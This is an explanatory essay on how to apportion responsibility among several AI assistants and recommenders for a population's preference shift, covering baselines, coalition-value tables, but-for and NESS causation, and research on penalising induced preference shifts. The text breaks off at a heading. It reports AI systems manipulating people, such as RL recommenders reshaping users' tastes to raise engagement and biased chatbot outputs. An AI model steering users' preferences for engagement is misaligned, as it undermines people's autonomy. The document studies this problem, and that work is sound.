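# Apportioning responsibility for collective preference change among many AI systems

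## What it means for many AI systems to change a population's preferences together

A collective preference shift is a change in the distribution of what a population wants or values, rather than in one person's preferences. If the share of a country's adults who would rather rent than buy a home rises from 40 to 50 per cent over five years, the population has shifted by 10 percentage points, regardless of which individuals changed their minds. Populations have always shifted like this under the influence of families, churches, newspapers, prices and wars. Two kinds of AI system now influence them too. Recommender systems pick and rank what people see on platforms such as YouTube or X. Assistants are chatbots and writing tools that run on large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text after training on huge quantities of it.

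Many people use several AI systems. Someone may read a feed that one company ranks, ask a second company's assistant about it, and accept a third company's suggested wording when replying to a friend. If the population's preferences then shift, apportionment means assigning each system a share of responsibility for the shift, usually as a percentage. No study found so far does this for named AI systems and a measured population-wide shift. Existing work provides methods for dividing effects, mostly from philosophy, statistics and game theory, and measurements that each cover part of the problem.

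### Preference, opinion and behaviour

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It belongs to someone, concerns value rather than fact, and ranks one thing against another. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) want a broader notion that includes any mental process, conscious or automatic, that causes liking or disliking.

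An opinion is a position on some question, and it often mixes a preference with a belief about the facts. A person who turns against nuclear power may have come to care more about safety or to think accidents are more likely. Behaviour is what people do, such as clicking, buying, voting or following an account.

Researchers can observe behaviour and ask for opinions, but they have to infer preferences. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models each user as having an internal state, such as preferences or attention span, and outputs, such as clicks. In its toy example, watch time equals video quality multiplied by attention span, so a rise in watch time could come from a longer attention span or from better videos.

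In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed avoiding the difficulty by defining preference as choice, with no mental state behind it, but most economists did not follow him. Franklin and colleagues also cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that, without further assumptions, nobody can learn from behaviour alone both what a person prefers and how rational the person is. Someone who keeps smoking, for example, may prefer to smoke or may be failing to act on a preference to quit. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out that a system may also distort a preference long before the person's behaviour changes, so a short study could miss the effect.

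Asking people directly also has faults, since they may misreport their preferences and the question itself may influence their answers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told the odds of survival than when told the equivalent risk of death.

Whether a feed algorithm appears to have changed people's preferences can depend on how those preferences are measured. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023; 4,965 of them completed the final survey. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions about current politics in a conservative direction and made users more likely to follow conservative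 accounts, but it had no detectable effect on self-reported partisanship. The University of St.Gallen's summary suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. The outcomes that shifted included how people ranked policy areas by priority, which is about as close as a survey gets to measuring preferences. The claim that X's feed changed preferences is therefore defensible for policy priorities but unsupported for partisanship.

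### Why a population's shift is not the sum of personal changes

Most experiments on AI assistants study their effects on people individually. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in which slanted autocomplete suggestions shifted people's reported attitudes. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* suggests that a biased model used by large numbers of people could sway a whole population. That may well be right, but it doesn't follow directly from the effects on individuals, because people also change one another.

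Statisticians call it interference when one user's exposure to an AI system changes other users' preferences. Vaccination is a familiar example of interference, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect unvaccinated classmates. *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases* defines this indirect effect by comparing unvaccinated people in a partly vaccinated population with unvaccinated people in a population where nobody has the vaccine. Causal inference generally assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect other people's outcomes, but *Designs for Vaccine Studies* notes that this assumption usually fails for infectious diseases.

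An assistant's text can also reach people who don't use the assistant. In the group discussions of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants could send messages that an AI suggested, and they sent 96.3 per cent of the suggestions they adopted unchanged. Between 18 and 26 per cent of participants, depending on the type of assistance, used no suggestions but still read the messages that heavy users sent.

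Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, worked out how far such effects can build up. Their model puts an AI editor between the members of a social network. Each person i starts with an innate opinion x_i(0) between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step the person forms a new opinion from the innate one and from what neighbours appear to think:

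x_i(t+1) = λ_i · x_i(0) + (1 − λ_i) · Σ_j W_ij · f(x_j(t))

Here λ_i is the person's stubbornness, W_ij is the weight that person i gives to neighbour j, and f is the editor, which turns the opinion j holds into the opinion that others read. In the simplest case the editor pulls every opinion a fraction 1 − m of the way towards some fixed value ν. Before anyone reads anyone else, its average effect is (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)), where x̄(0) is the average innate opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this the one-off bias. If everyone is equally stubborn, and each person gives out as much influence in total as they take in, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the one-off bias multiplied by

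(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.2, m = 0.9, ν = 0.7 and an average innate opinion of 0.4, the editor moves the average post by 0.03, but the population's average opinion ends up about 0.086 higher, nearly three times as much. The shift grows because people read the edited posts, change their opinions a little, and write new posts that the editor pushes again. When people are more stubborn, at λ = 0.5, the population's shift is only about 0.91 times the editor's, so the network slightly damps the bias.

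Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, in which 60 per cent of users edited their posts with a single LLM. Average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. Because the opinions were simulated, this figure shows what could happen under the model's assumptions and does not estimate what has happened.

Shared norms are another reason personal changes don't simply add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* draws on Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a norm rests on a conditional preference (I would rather conform, provided others do) and the belief that others will conform. On this account, an assistant could change what people do by changing what they believe about their neighbours, without changing their underlying tastes. Behaviour may also change little until enough people expect the change, and then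 change a great deal at once.

Interference still needs testing case by case. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a healthcare experiment, gave some patients access to a chatbot and also examined patients without access who saw the same physicians. It found no sign that the physicians had changed how they treated this second group. A population's preferences can also shift even if no individual's preferences change. Kanwal and Tran cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. Anyone measuring change over decades has to subtract the effect of generational replacement before attributing any of the shift to AI systems.

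### Who contributes

Assistants contribute to preference change through advice, suggested wording and edits, and they also affect people other than the user. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a scoping review, collects cases in which assistants built for one user affected colleagues, friends and nearby strangers. Recommender platforms contribute by choosing what people see. Dean and colleagues stress that these platforms also influence creators, who decide what to make partly based on what the ranking rewards.

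Creators, campaigners and advertisers are contributors in their own right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes malicious actors who have tried to change political opinions with AI, and companies that are starting to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations. According to the report, real-world influence of this kind has been documented but is not yet widespread. AI providers that investigated influence operations found little evidence that people widely shared the material.

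Users also contribute to the change in preferences. In the X experiment, the algorithm led people to follow conservative activist accounts, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. The platform's ranking, the activists' posts and the users' own follows all affected what those users read next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a slower feedback loop, in which LLMs learn from human preference data while influencing the preferences of the people who supply it. Users therefore help shape later assistants.

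What counts as a single contributor is partly a matter of choice. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited a feature on X in which xAI's model Grok adds context to posts. Across 78 posts about abortion, Grok supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers deleted one of X's four written guidelines, which included an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the bias was no longer statistically significant. One could count Grok as a single contributor or count the model and the guideline separately, and this choice would change how responsibility is divided.

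Even a study of one chatbot has to account for the others its participants use. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people using personalised language models, reran its analyses with participants' self-reported AI use as an extra variable, and its preregistered results held. The check is sensible but coarse, because frequency of use does not distinguish one outside chatbot from another.

### Three questions inside "who is responsible?"

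Someone who asks which system is responsible for a shift may want to know whether a system was a cause of it, how much of it the system contributed, or who should answer for it. Causation is a yes-or-no question, while contribution is an amount, measured in points or percentages. Answerability also depends on factors such as knowledge, control and duty, and courts apply their own rules to decide it.

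A party's share of responsibility for a change in preferences can differ from its share in causing it. A user who follows an activist account is a cause of their own change of mind, possibly a large one, but hardly anyone would hold them responsible for it. A company that contributed one point of a ten-point shift might deserve most of the blame if it alone acted on purpose.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) applies the term "responsibility gap" to LLMs. The term describes cases where a learning system produces a significant outcome for which no single human can straightforwardly take full responsibility. Engineers, designers, platform owners, regulators and users all have some influence, but none of them controls a particular output, and each can blame the others. Ordinary people also disagree about who is responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot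 behaviour, 13 participants held the model itself responsible in a scenario involving opaque reasoning, 11 the company and 2 the user. These numbers are very small, and participants' opinions may differ from who actually contributed.

### Three assistants and ten points

Suppose three assistants, A, B and C, are active in a country, the share of people who prefer some option rises by 10 percentage points, and nothing else affects that share. Let v(S), the coalition value, be the shift that would occur if only the systems in the set S were active. Here are three ways the same 10-point rise could come about.

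| Active systems, S | Version 1: separate audiences | Version 2: any one is enough | Version 3: A and B both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| A, C | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Researchers can observe only the bottom row, which is identical in all three versions. Even a perfect survey of the population would find 10 points in each case and would not show which version was correct. The other rows describe situations that did not occur, so researchers have to estimate them through experiments, modelling, or observing what happens when a system disappears. Calculating the but-for effect of one system requires two rows, while calculating the Shapley value requires all eight.

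Version 1 is the easy case, where the contributions of 5, 3 and 2 add up to the joint figure. This requires separate audiences that don't influence each other, since interference between A's users and B's users could push the joint figure above or below the sum.

Version 2 is an extreme, but there is some reason to think reality leans towards it. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared LLMs from five families and found largely similar biases across topics, possibly because the developers train on overlapping internet data. But similar biases alone would not let B produce the whole shift. A's and C's users would also have to move to B when their own assistant vanished (substitution), or B's influence would have to reach them through other people.

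Version 3 could come about through a norm. Suppose people take up the option only once they expect most others to. A and B each persuade too few people to create that expectation, but together they persuade enough. C never mentions the option.

Version 2 is awkward because of a very old idea, that a cause must make a difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes David Lewis, who describes this as a difference from what would have happened without the cause. Removing A from version 2 leaves the 10-point shift in place, and so does removing B or C. If a cause must make a difference in this sense, none of the three caused the shift, even though together they plainly produced it.

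Two different situations can produce that result. One is overdetermination, in which several causes are present and fewer than all of them would have been enough. For example, two people shove a stuck door at the same moment, and either could have opened it alone. Lewis thought symmetrical cases like this are poor tests of a theory of causation, because people have no clear judgement about them.

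In preemption, one cause produces an outcome that a backup would otherwise have produced. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, uses the example of Suzy, who throws a rock and shatters a bottle. If a friend beside her would have thrown had she not, the bottle would have broken either way, but most people would readily say that Suzy broke it and the friend did not.

Two stories fit version 2. In the first, everyone consulted all three assistants in the same week and heard the same slant from each. In the second, everyone asked A first and changed their minds immediately, so B and C had nobody left to persuade, although either would have persuaded them if A had been absent. A's role in the second story resembles Suzy's. The values of v(S) are the same in both stories, so telling them apart requires a record of who used which assistant and when, which no v(S) table contains.

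## Measuring one system's effect against a baseline

To fill in the unobserved rows of that table, researchers have to imagine the country with some of the assistants missing. This imagined situation is the baseline, and an assistant's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened in the baseline. Most formal work on baselines concerns one AI system and one user, and even there the choice of baseline is not obvious. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) points out that anyone who says a system influenced a person has to answer the question "relative to what?".

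### Natural preference shifts

In an earlier paper from the same group, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted designers to estimate how a ranking algorithm would change its users' preferences before releasing it. People also change their minds for other reasons, so comparing users' later preferences with their starting ones would attribute too much change to the algorithm. Carroll and colleagues therefore proposed comparing with natural preference shifts, the changes that would have happened without the recommender's steering. Ideally, these would be the changes in someone who could take in all the available content directly and decide freely what to make of it. Nobody has data on such a person, so they instead used the preferences that the same user would develop with a recommender that shows random items.

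Their distance measure treats a user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and an item of content as another list, x_t. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's value to the user, x_t · u_t. The distance is

D = Σ_t E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · u_t^nat ]

where x_t is the item the user picked with the algorithm running, u_t is the user's preferences under the algorithm, u_t^nat is the preferences the user would have had with the random recommender, and E is an average over chance. Suppose a feed has gradually turned someone into a horror fan, who now picks a film worth 8 to them. With the random recommender they would have valued the same film at 2. That choice adds 6 to the distance.

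No real data set records people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's preferences were represented as a direction on a circle, which started near 130 degrees and drifted towards preferences the user expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so an algorithm could increase engagement by pushing users there. They compared a "myopic" algorithm, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, to maximise engagement over a longer period. They also trained a penalised version of each, which received extra reward for items that users would have valued under their starting preferences and under their natural ones.

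| Algorithm | Value of chosen items to users as they became | Value of the same items under natural preferences | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 2.01 | 3.70 |
| RL | 7.49 | −1.09 | 8.58 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 4.57 | 0.71 |

The last column is the second minus the third. Ordinary RL produced the most engagement by changing people's preferences so that they enjoyed things they would otherwise have disliked. The penalised version produced about 30 per cent less engagement and reduced the distance by more than 90 per cent.

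These figures came from exact knowledge of the simulated users. A real designer would have to use logs of what people saw and chose to learn how preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated the same quantities with a model trained on such logs. The estimated distance was 3.53 for ordinary RL, where the true value was 8.58, and 1.54 for the penalised version, where the true value was 0.71. The order was right, which is enough for a designer choosing between two algorithms. But the estimated ratio between the distances was about 2.3 to 1 instead of about 12 to 1, even though the model had the correct rule for how users choose. Assigning shares of a shift requires the sizes as well as the order.

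D also can't be converted into percentage points of a population, because it measures a gap in how much people value their choices. It can be negative. For example, the items that users of penalised RL picked were worth 5.28 to them at the time and would have been worth 6.21 under their starting preferences. The random recommender also shifted its simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the other algorithms, so ordinary RL's distance is 7.57 from starting preferences and 8.58 from natural ones.

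### Removing the reason to shift preferences

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove a system's incentive to shift preferences instead of penalising the shift. It calls part of the world "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify how it should be and deliberately manipulating it could easily cause harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

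Farquhar and colleagues' simplest illustration is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and score each plan as though the person had stayed put. The short path then counts as blocked even if the agent pushes the person, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent does take the short path, so it can respond to changes in the delicate part of the world but has no reason to cause them.

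In general, let Z be the delicate part, a the action under consideration and ā some default action. The designers first work out how Z would have developed under the default action, and write this as Z_ā. They then score a by

U(a, Z_ā)

which is the total reward the system would collect by taking action a if Z had followed its default course regardless. Ordinary training uses U(a, Z_a), in which Z responds to the action. The name "path-specific objective" comes from counting an action's effects along some causal paths and ignoring those that run through Z. *Agent Incentives* contains an earlier version of the idea: *Agent Incentives* (2021) proposes rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, so that changing the user's opinions earns nothing extra.

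The method needs a course for Z to follow, which Farquhar and colleagues call its natural distribution. They suggest three ways to get one. Designers can simulate Z under a trustworthy policy, which is the most principled option but requires a good simulation of the whole system. They can write a rule for how preferences usually drift. Or they can freeze preferences as they are now, which is reasonable if little would have changed.

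Farquhar and colleagues tested all three variants in a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal and came back more often, and users became more interested in the kinds of article they saw. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender could legitimately influence. They used random recommendations as the trustworthy policy, and for the rule they assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. Over 100 repetitions, all three variants slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable change in loyalty. The random-policy variant did marginally better than the others.

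Preferences still drifted, though more slowly, and even a recommender that never learned anything caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that influence without a motive is unlikely to do damage. The simulated world was unstable because accurate recommendations meant showing people the same topic often, which strengthened their taste for it. A developer could therefore adopt a path-specific objective, have a good defence against the charge of manipulating people, and still have contributed several points to a national shift. The method is more useful for judging what the developer is answerable for than for measuring how much its system contributed.

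Experiments also cannot identify these path-specific effects over more than one time step without further assumptions. Researchers can build those assumptions into a simulation, but a country's preferences are harder to simulate than those of ten types of user.

### What changes when there are several systems

Both proposals model only one AI system. In the 2024 framework of Carroll and colleagues, the system has a set of actions, and a transition function gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person's preferences. The system influences someone if the distribution of their preference histories differs from the one that would arise if the system had always done nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the framework could also describe a collective's preferences. But if assistants A, B and C all operated in the same country, A's transition function would include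 everything B and C did as part of the environment.

Something similar would happen if A's developer used the 2022 method. The developer would learn how preferences change from logs of its own users, many of whom also talk to B and C. If it then simulated those users with a random version of A, the "natural" shift would still include B's and C's influence. The developer would have unintentionally adopted a baseline in which B and C remain in place.

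Every baseline includes an implicit assumption about what replaces the system. In version 1 of the running example, the assistants have separate audiences and A accounts for 5 of the 10 points. If A's users would otherwise have had no assistant, A's effect is 5. If they would have had last year's model, which would have produced a shift of 4 points, the effect is 1. If the developer could have released a more careful model that produced half a point, the effect of releasing this one instead is 4.5. If A's users would have moved to B and heard the same slant there, the effect is 0. Researchers who study platform removals try to measure substitution for this reason. Performative power, the largest average change that one firm could cause by changing its own algorithm, also depends on which alternative algorithms are included.

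A random policy is a natural replacement for a recommender because it can draw from an existing catalogue. But the catalogue isn't neutral, because creators have already adapted their work to earlier rankings. A random policy also works badly for assistants, since people would soon stop using a chatbot that produced random words. Kanwal and Tran say the replacement should depend on the setting. It might be minimal intervention in some cases, or a human tutor for an educational assistant. Doing nothing isn't necessarily harmless, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes about methods that keep AI agents close to an inaction baseline. For example, if A mostly corrects falsehoods that B and C spread, removing A would make things worse.

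The analyst also has to decide whether the other systems stay fixed, adapt or are removed too. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example in which an AI suggests treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override it. Changing the AI's suggestion from treatment C to treatment E might save the patient because E is better, or because E prompts the clinician to step in with something else. The total effect is the same in both cases, so the paper separates them by comparing three worlds. In the first the AI suggests C, and in the second it suggests E. In the third the AI acts as it did in the first, while the clinician acts as they would have in the second, so any difference in outcome between the first and third worlds must come through the clinician. In the paper's simulations, other agents' behaviour often accounted for much of an action's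 effect.

When one system affects an outcome through another, the effect is easy to count twice. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) describes a grid-world experiment in which a planner tells an agent which object to pick up. Changing the planner's instruction had the same total effect as changing the agent's pickup directly, and all of the planner's effect came through the agent's response. Adding the two totals would therefore give twice the real change.

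In version 3 of the assistants example, A and B are both needed to establish a norm. If A disappears and B carries on as before, the shift falls from 10 to 0, so A's effect is 10. If B's developer responds to A's absence by promoting the option hard enough to establish the norm alone, A's effect is 0. If B disappears along with A, the shift also falls from 10 to 0, but those 10 points are the joint effect of A and B. To measure A's effect in a world without B, the analyst has to compare A alone with no assistants, which gives 0.

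The remaining choice is when the comparison starts. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied this for agents that should avoid disrupting their surroundings. One option is to compare the present with the state of the world when the agent started. This works if nothing else changes, but otherwise it counts any permanent change against the agent, whoever made it. In their simulated sushi restaurant, this gave the agent a reason to take a dish off the conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. Using a population's starting preferences as the baseline has the same defect, since it attributes to an assistant the effects of generational replacement and everything else that happened.

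Comparing with a world in which the agent had been inactive from the start fixes that. Krakovna and colleagues also considered a baseline that is reset at each step and assumes the agent skipped only its latest action. By itself, this baseline misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later, the baseline by then already has the vase on the belt, so the breakage isn't counted as the agent's effect. They therefore project what would happen with and without the latest action and compare the results. An assistant that makes people slightly more receptive to an idea they'll meet next year poses the same problem.

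A system's measured effect can depend on when the comparison starts and when the effect is measured. Suppose that in version 2, where any one assistant is enough, A launches in January and has moved the population by 10 points by the end of March. B and C launch in April and would have produced the same shift by the end of June if A had never existed. If the baseline removes A from January onward, A's effect is 10 points at the end of March and 0 at the end of June. If the baseline removes A only from April onward, A's effect is 0 on both dates, because people have already changed their minds and removing A doesn't change them back.

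### Scoring the three assistants

Two of the many possible baselines are easy to calculate from the v(S) table. The but-for effect of A is the shift with every system present minus the shift with only A removed, v({A,B,C}) − v({B,C}). The add-first effect of A is the shift A would produce alone, v({A}).

| | Version 1: separate audiences | Version 2: any one is enough | Version 3: A and B both required |
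|---|---|---|---|
| But-for effects of A, B, C | 5, 3, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 10, 10, 0 |
| Sum of but-for effects | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Add-first effects of A, B, C | 5, 3, 2 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Sum of add-first effects | 10 | 30 | 0 |

The actual shift is 10 points in every version. Both scores divide it correctly in version 1, but both are wrong in versions 2 and 3, and the direction of the error is predictable.

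Contributions overlap when a newcomer adds less, or at least no more, the more systems are already active. Mathematicians call such a v submodular: if every system in S is also in T, and system i is in neither, then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≥ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)

Contributions reinforce each other when the inequality runs the other way, which makes v supermodular. Version 2 is submodular and version 3 is supermodular.

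Now let N be the set of all n systems, and switch them on one at a time in any order. Write S_k for the first k systems, and suppose that v is 0 when no system is active. The steps must add up to the total:

v(N) = Σ_k [ v(S_k) − v(S_{k−1}) ]

The but-for effect of system k is v(N) − v(N without k), which is what k would add if it joined last. Suppose the systems join one at a time, so that the amounts they add sum to v(N). If v is submodular, each system k adds at least its but-for effect when it joins, because the systems that joined before it all belong to N without k. The but-for effects therefore sum to at most v(N). If v is supermodular, the inequalities reverse and the but-for effects sum to at least v(N).

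The same argument works in reverse for add-first effects. With overlap, k adds at least as much when it is the only system present as it does at its turn, so add-first effects sum to at least the total. With reinforcement, they sum to at most the total. If preferences would have drifted without any AI, the rule applies to the shift minus that drift.

Real populations may mix the two patterns. Suppose a norm takes hold once any two of the three assistants promote it. Removing one leaves two, so every but-for effect is 0. Adding one alone does nothing, so every add-first effect is also 0. Neither method attributes any of the population's 10-point shift to any assistant. The second assistant reinforces the first and the third is redundant, so v is neither submodular nor supermodular and the rule gives no bound.

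### If every developer discounts the others

The zeros in version 2 also matter for policy. Suppose all three developers adopt a penalty in the spirit of Carroll and colleagues, and each reasonably limits it to the shift beyond what the other two systems would have caused. In version 2 this excess is 0 for A, B and C, so no developer incurs a penalty even though the population shifts by 10 points.

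The 2024 definition of influence can lead to the same result. If everyone hears the same slant from all three assistants in the same week, removing any one assistant leaves people's preference histories unchanged, so none of the three influences anyone in the formal sense. If everyone asks A first and the others would have persuaded them a month later, the histories with and without A differ for that month, so A has a temporary influence under the definition.

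Suppose that promoting the option earns each developer 1, and that each pays 1 for every point of excess shift. If all three promote it, nobody pays and nobody has a reason to stop. If none of them promote it, a developer that started would cause 10 points by itself and pay 10 to earn 1, so nobody would start. Both situations are stable. The penalty would therefore protect a country whose preferences no assistant has yet pushed, but it would not deter developers in a country where two or more assistants already push the same way.

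Charging every developer for the whole 10 points would not help either, because a developer that stopped would still pay the same penalty, since the shift would continue without it. Charging each developer for its add-first effect would work in version 2, because a developer that stopped would avoid the penalty for 10 points. But in version 3 this method would charge nobody, because neither A nor B can produce the shift alone.

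### When users influence each other

Version 1 adds up only because its separate audiences don't influence each other. The editor model of Tsirtsis and colleagues can show what happens when they do. Suppose half of the population edits posts with A and half with B, both halves start with the same average opinion, and everyone reads posts from both halves equally. As before, stubbornness is 0.2, the average innate opinion is 0.4, and the editors pull each post a tenth of the way towards 0.7.

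With both editors running, average opinion rises by 0.086, as before. With A alone, only half of the posts are edited, so the average pull is 0.05 instead of 0.1, and the rise is

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.050

The same holds for B. A's but-for effect is therefore 0.086 − 0.050, or about 0.036. The two but-for effects add up to 0.071, less than the total of 0.086, and the two add-first effects add up to 0.100, which is more. The contributions overlap even though the audiences are separate, because once A's users have drawn opinion towards 0.7, B has less distance left to close.

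The effects of opposing systems can cancel out completely. If B pulled posts towards 0.1, average opinion wouldn't move, although removing either system would move it by 0.05. Both systems have real effects, but a percentage share of a zero shift has no meaning.

Interference also undermines the most obvious measurement, which is to compare A's users with everyone else. Suppose A is the only system. In this model the comparison would show no difference, because an editor changes what other people read and both groups read the same posts. Yet A has moved both groups by 0.05. The correct baseline for any one person is a country where nobody has A, because taking A away from that person alone leaves nearly all of its influence in place.

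Most single-user models cannot represent this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explicitly contrasts them with its own model of a population, in which the effect of aligning AI closely to people's preferences depends on who is connected to whom and how varied people are. Kanwal and Tran also argue that the problem cannot be reduced to separate individuals once people's preferences evolve together. Their own measure would need some repair before it could be applied to a population, because it takes the distance between average preferences under the system and under the baseline. If an assistant moved half of the country 10 points one way and the other half 10 points the other way, the averages would match and the measured influence would be zero. The 2024 definition of Carroll and colleagues compares whole distributions and would register the split, but it can only establish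 whether there was influence, not how much.

### When systems learn from each other

Developers sometimes train models on text that other models wrote, either on purpose or because such text is common on the internet. If B was trained on text that A wrote, "the country without A" could mean the present country with A switched off, or a country in which A never existed and B learned from different text.

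Suppose that in version 1, one of B's 3 points comes from a slant that B picked up from A's writing. If we switch A off today, B still produces 3 points, so v({B,C}) is 5 and A's but-for effect is 5. If A had never existed, B would have produced only 2 points, so v({B,C}) would be 4 and A's but-for effect would be 6. B's but-for effect is still 3, because removing B removes all of its points, including the one it got from A. The three effects are now 6, 3 and 2, which add up to 11 rather than 10 because that point is counted for both A and B.

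Both figures for A are valid. The switched-off baseline suits a regulator considering a ban, since a ban would not retrain B. The never-existed baseline suits a historian, or anyone who thinks A's developer should answer for what A passed on. But a v(S) table has only one entry for B and C together, so whoever fills it in has to choose between B as it is now and B as it would have been if A had never existed.

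A can also influence B through people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* describes how models learn from the preferences of users whom models have already influenced, so B could inherit A's slant even if B's developer never used A's text. Tracing this would require something like the three-world comparison of Triantafyllou and colleagues, with B's training in place of the clinician. Such effects generally cannot be identified from observed behaviour and a causal diagram alone. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore add an assumption about how chance enters each decision, but it is unknown whether anything similar holds for the training of language models.

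Similar slants in A and B do not prove that A influenced B, because both might have learned from the same older sources. In that case, B would be the same even if A had never existed.

### What makes a baseline well defined

A baseline for A is well defined if it picks out one answer in principle, even if no one can measure it. The analyst must specify what A's users would have had instead and how everyone would have responded, including other developers, creators and the users themselves. If systems learn from each other, the analyst must also specify which version of B is running. The comparison needs a start date, a measurement date, and a stated feature of the distribution, such as the percentage who prefer renting. The change must apply to the whole population at once, so that interference is part of the effect instead of contaminating it. People and systems must also behave regularly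 enough for the altered country to have a definite outcome, or at least a definite range of likely ones. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests agents in a chaotic simulated world, treats the baseline as a distribution of states, sampled by running the world repeatedly without the agent's actions. On this approach, the effect of A would be the difference between two distributions, or between their averages.

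Overdetermination does not violate any of these conditions. In version 2, A's but-for effect (what would change if A were withdrawn while its rivals stayed) is 0, and its add-first effect (what A could do without them) is 10. Both are well defined, but they measure different things, so no further data about the country would show that one of them is the real effect.

The conditions require an analyst to make each choice but give no rule for making it. An assistant could be replaced by nothing, a random policy, an earlier version, a careful version or a rival. Combined with three assumptions about the other systems and two starting dates, these options alone give up to 30 baselines for one assistant. Some purposes narrow the choice. A regulator considering a ban should use a baseline in which rivals adapt, because they would adapt to a real ban, and a developer choosing between two releases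 should compare those two. Dividing responsibility for a past shift does not single out a baseline in this way, and in version 2 the choice of baseline can change A's score from 0 to the full 10 points.

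## Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

In version 2, where any one assistant is enough, none of the three passes the but-for test. Lawyers and philosophers know this problem from smaller cases, such as two gunmen who hit the same victim at the same moment, and treat it as a problem about actual causation, meaning what caused a particular event. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example of a claim about actual causation, that David got cancer last year because he smoked for 30 years.

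### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test in the 1980s to remedy the failings of the but-for test, as *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) recounts. Halpern's *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) explains that under this test, an event is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of events that all happened, were together enough for the outcome, and would not have been enough without that event.

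In version 2, each assistant's slant was enough by itself for the 10-point shift, so A, B and C are all causes. In version 3, A and B were enough together but not separately, so both are causes. C is not, because any set that is enough with C is also enough without it. The test also works for the norm that needs any two of the three assistants, where every but-for and add-first effect was 0. Any pair was enough and no single assistant was, so all three are causes.

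The test's weak point is the word "enough". Even if everyone asked A first, B's slant would have been enough to produce the shift without A's, so the test seems to count B as a cause even though it played no part. Halpern objects that the test does not define sufficiency.

*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines a set of events as sufficient if it guarantees the outcome whatever values all the other variables in the model take, and applies this test to each link in a causal chain. A's slant led to A persuading people, which guaranteed the shift. B's slant persuaded nobody, so no chain runs from B to the shift.

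### The Halpern–Pearl definition

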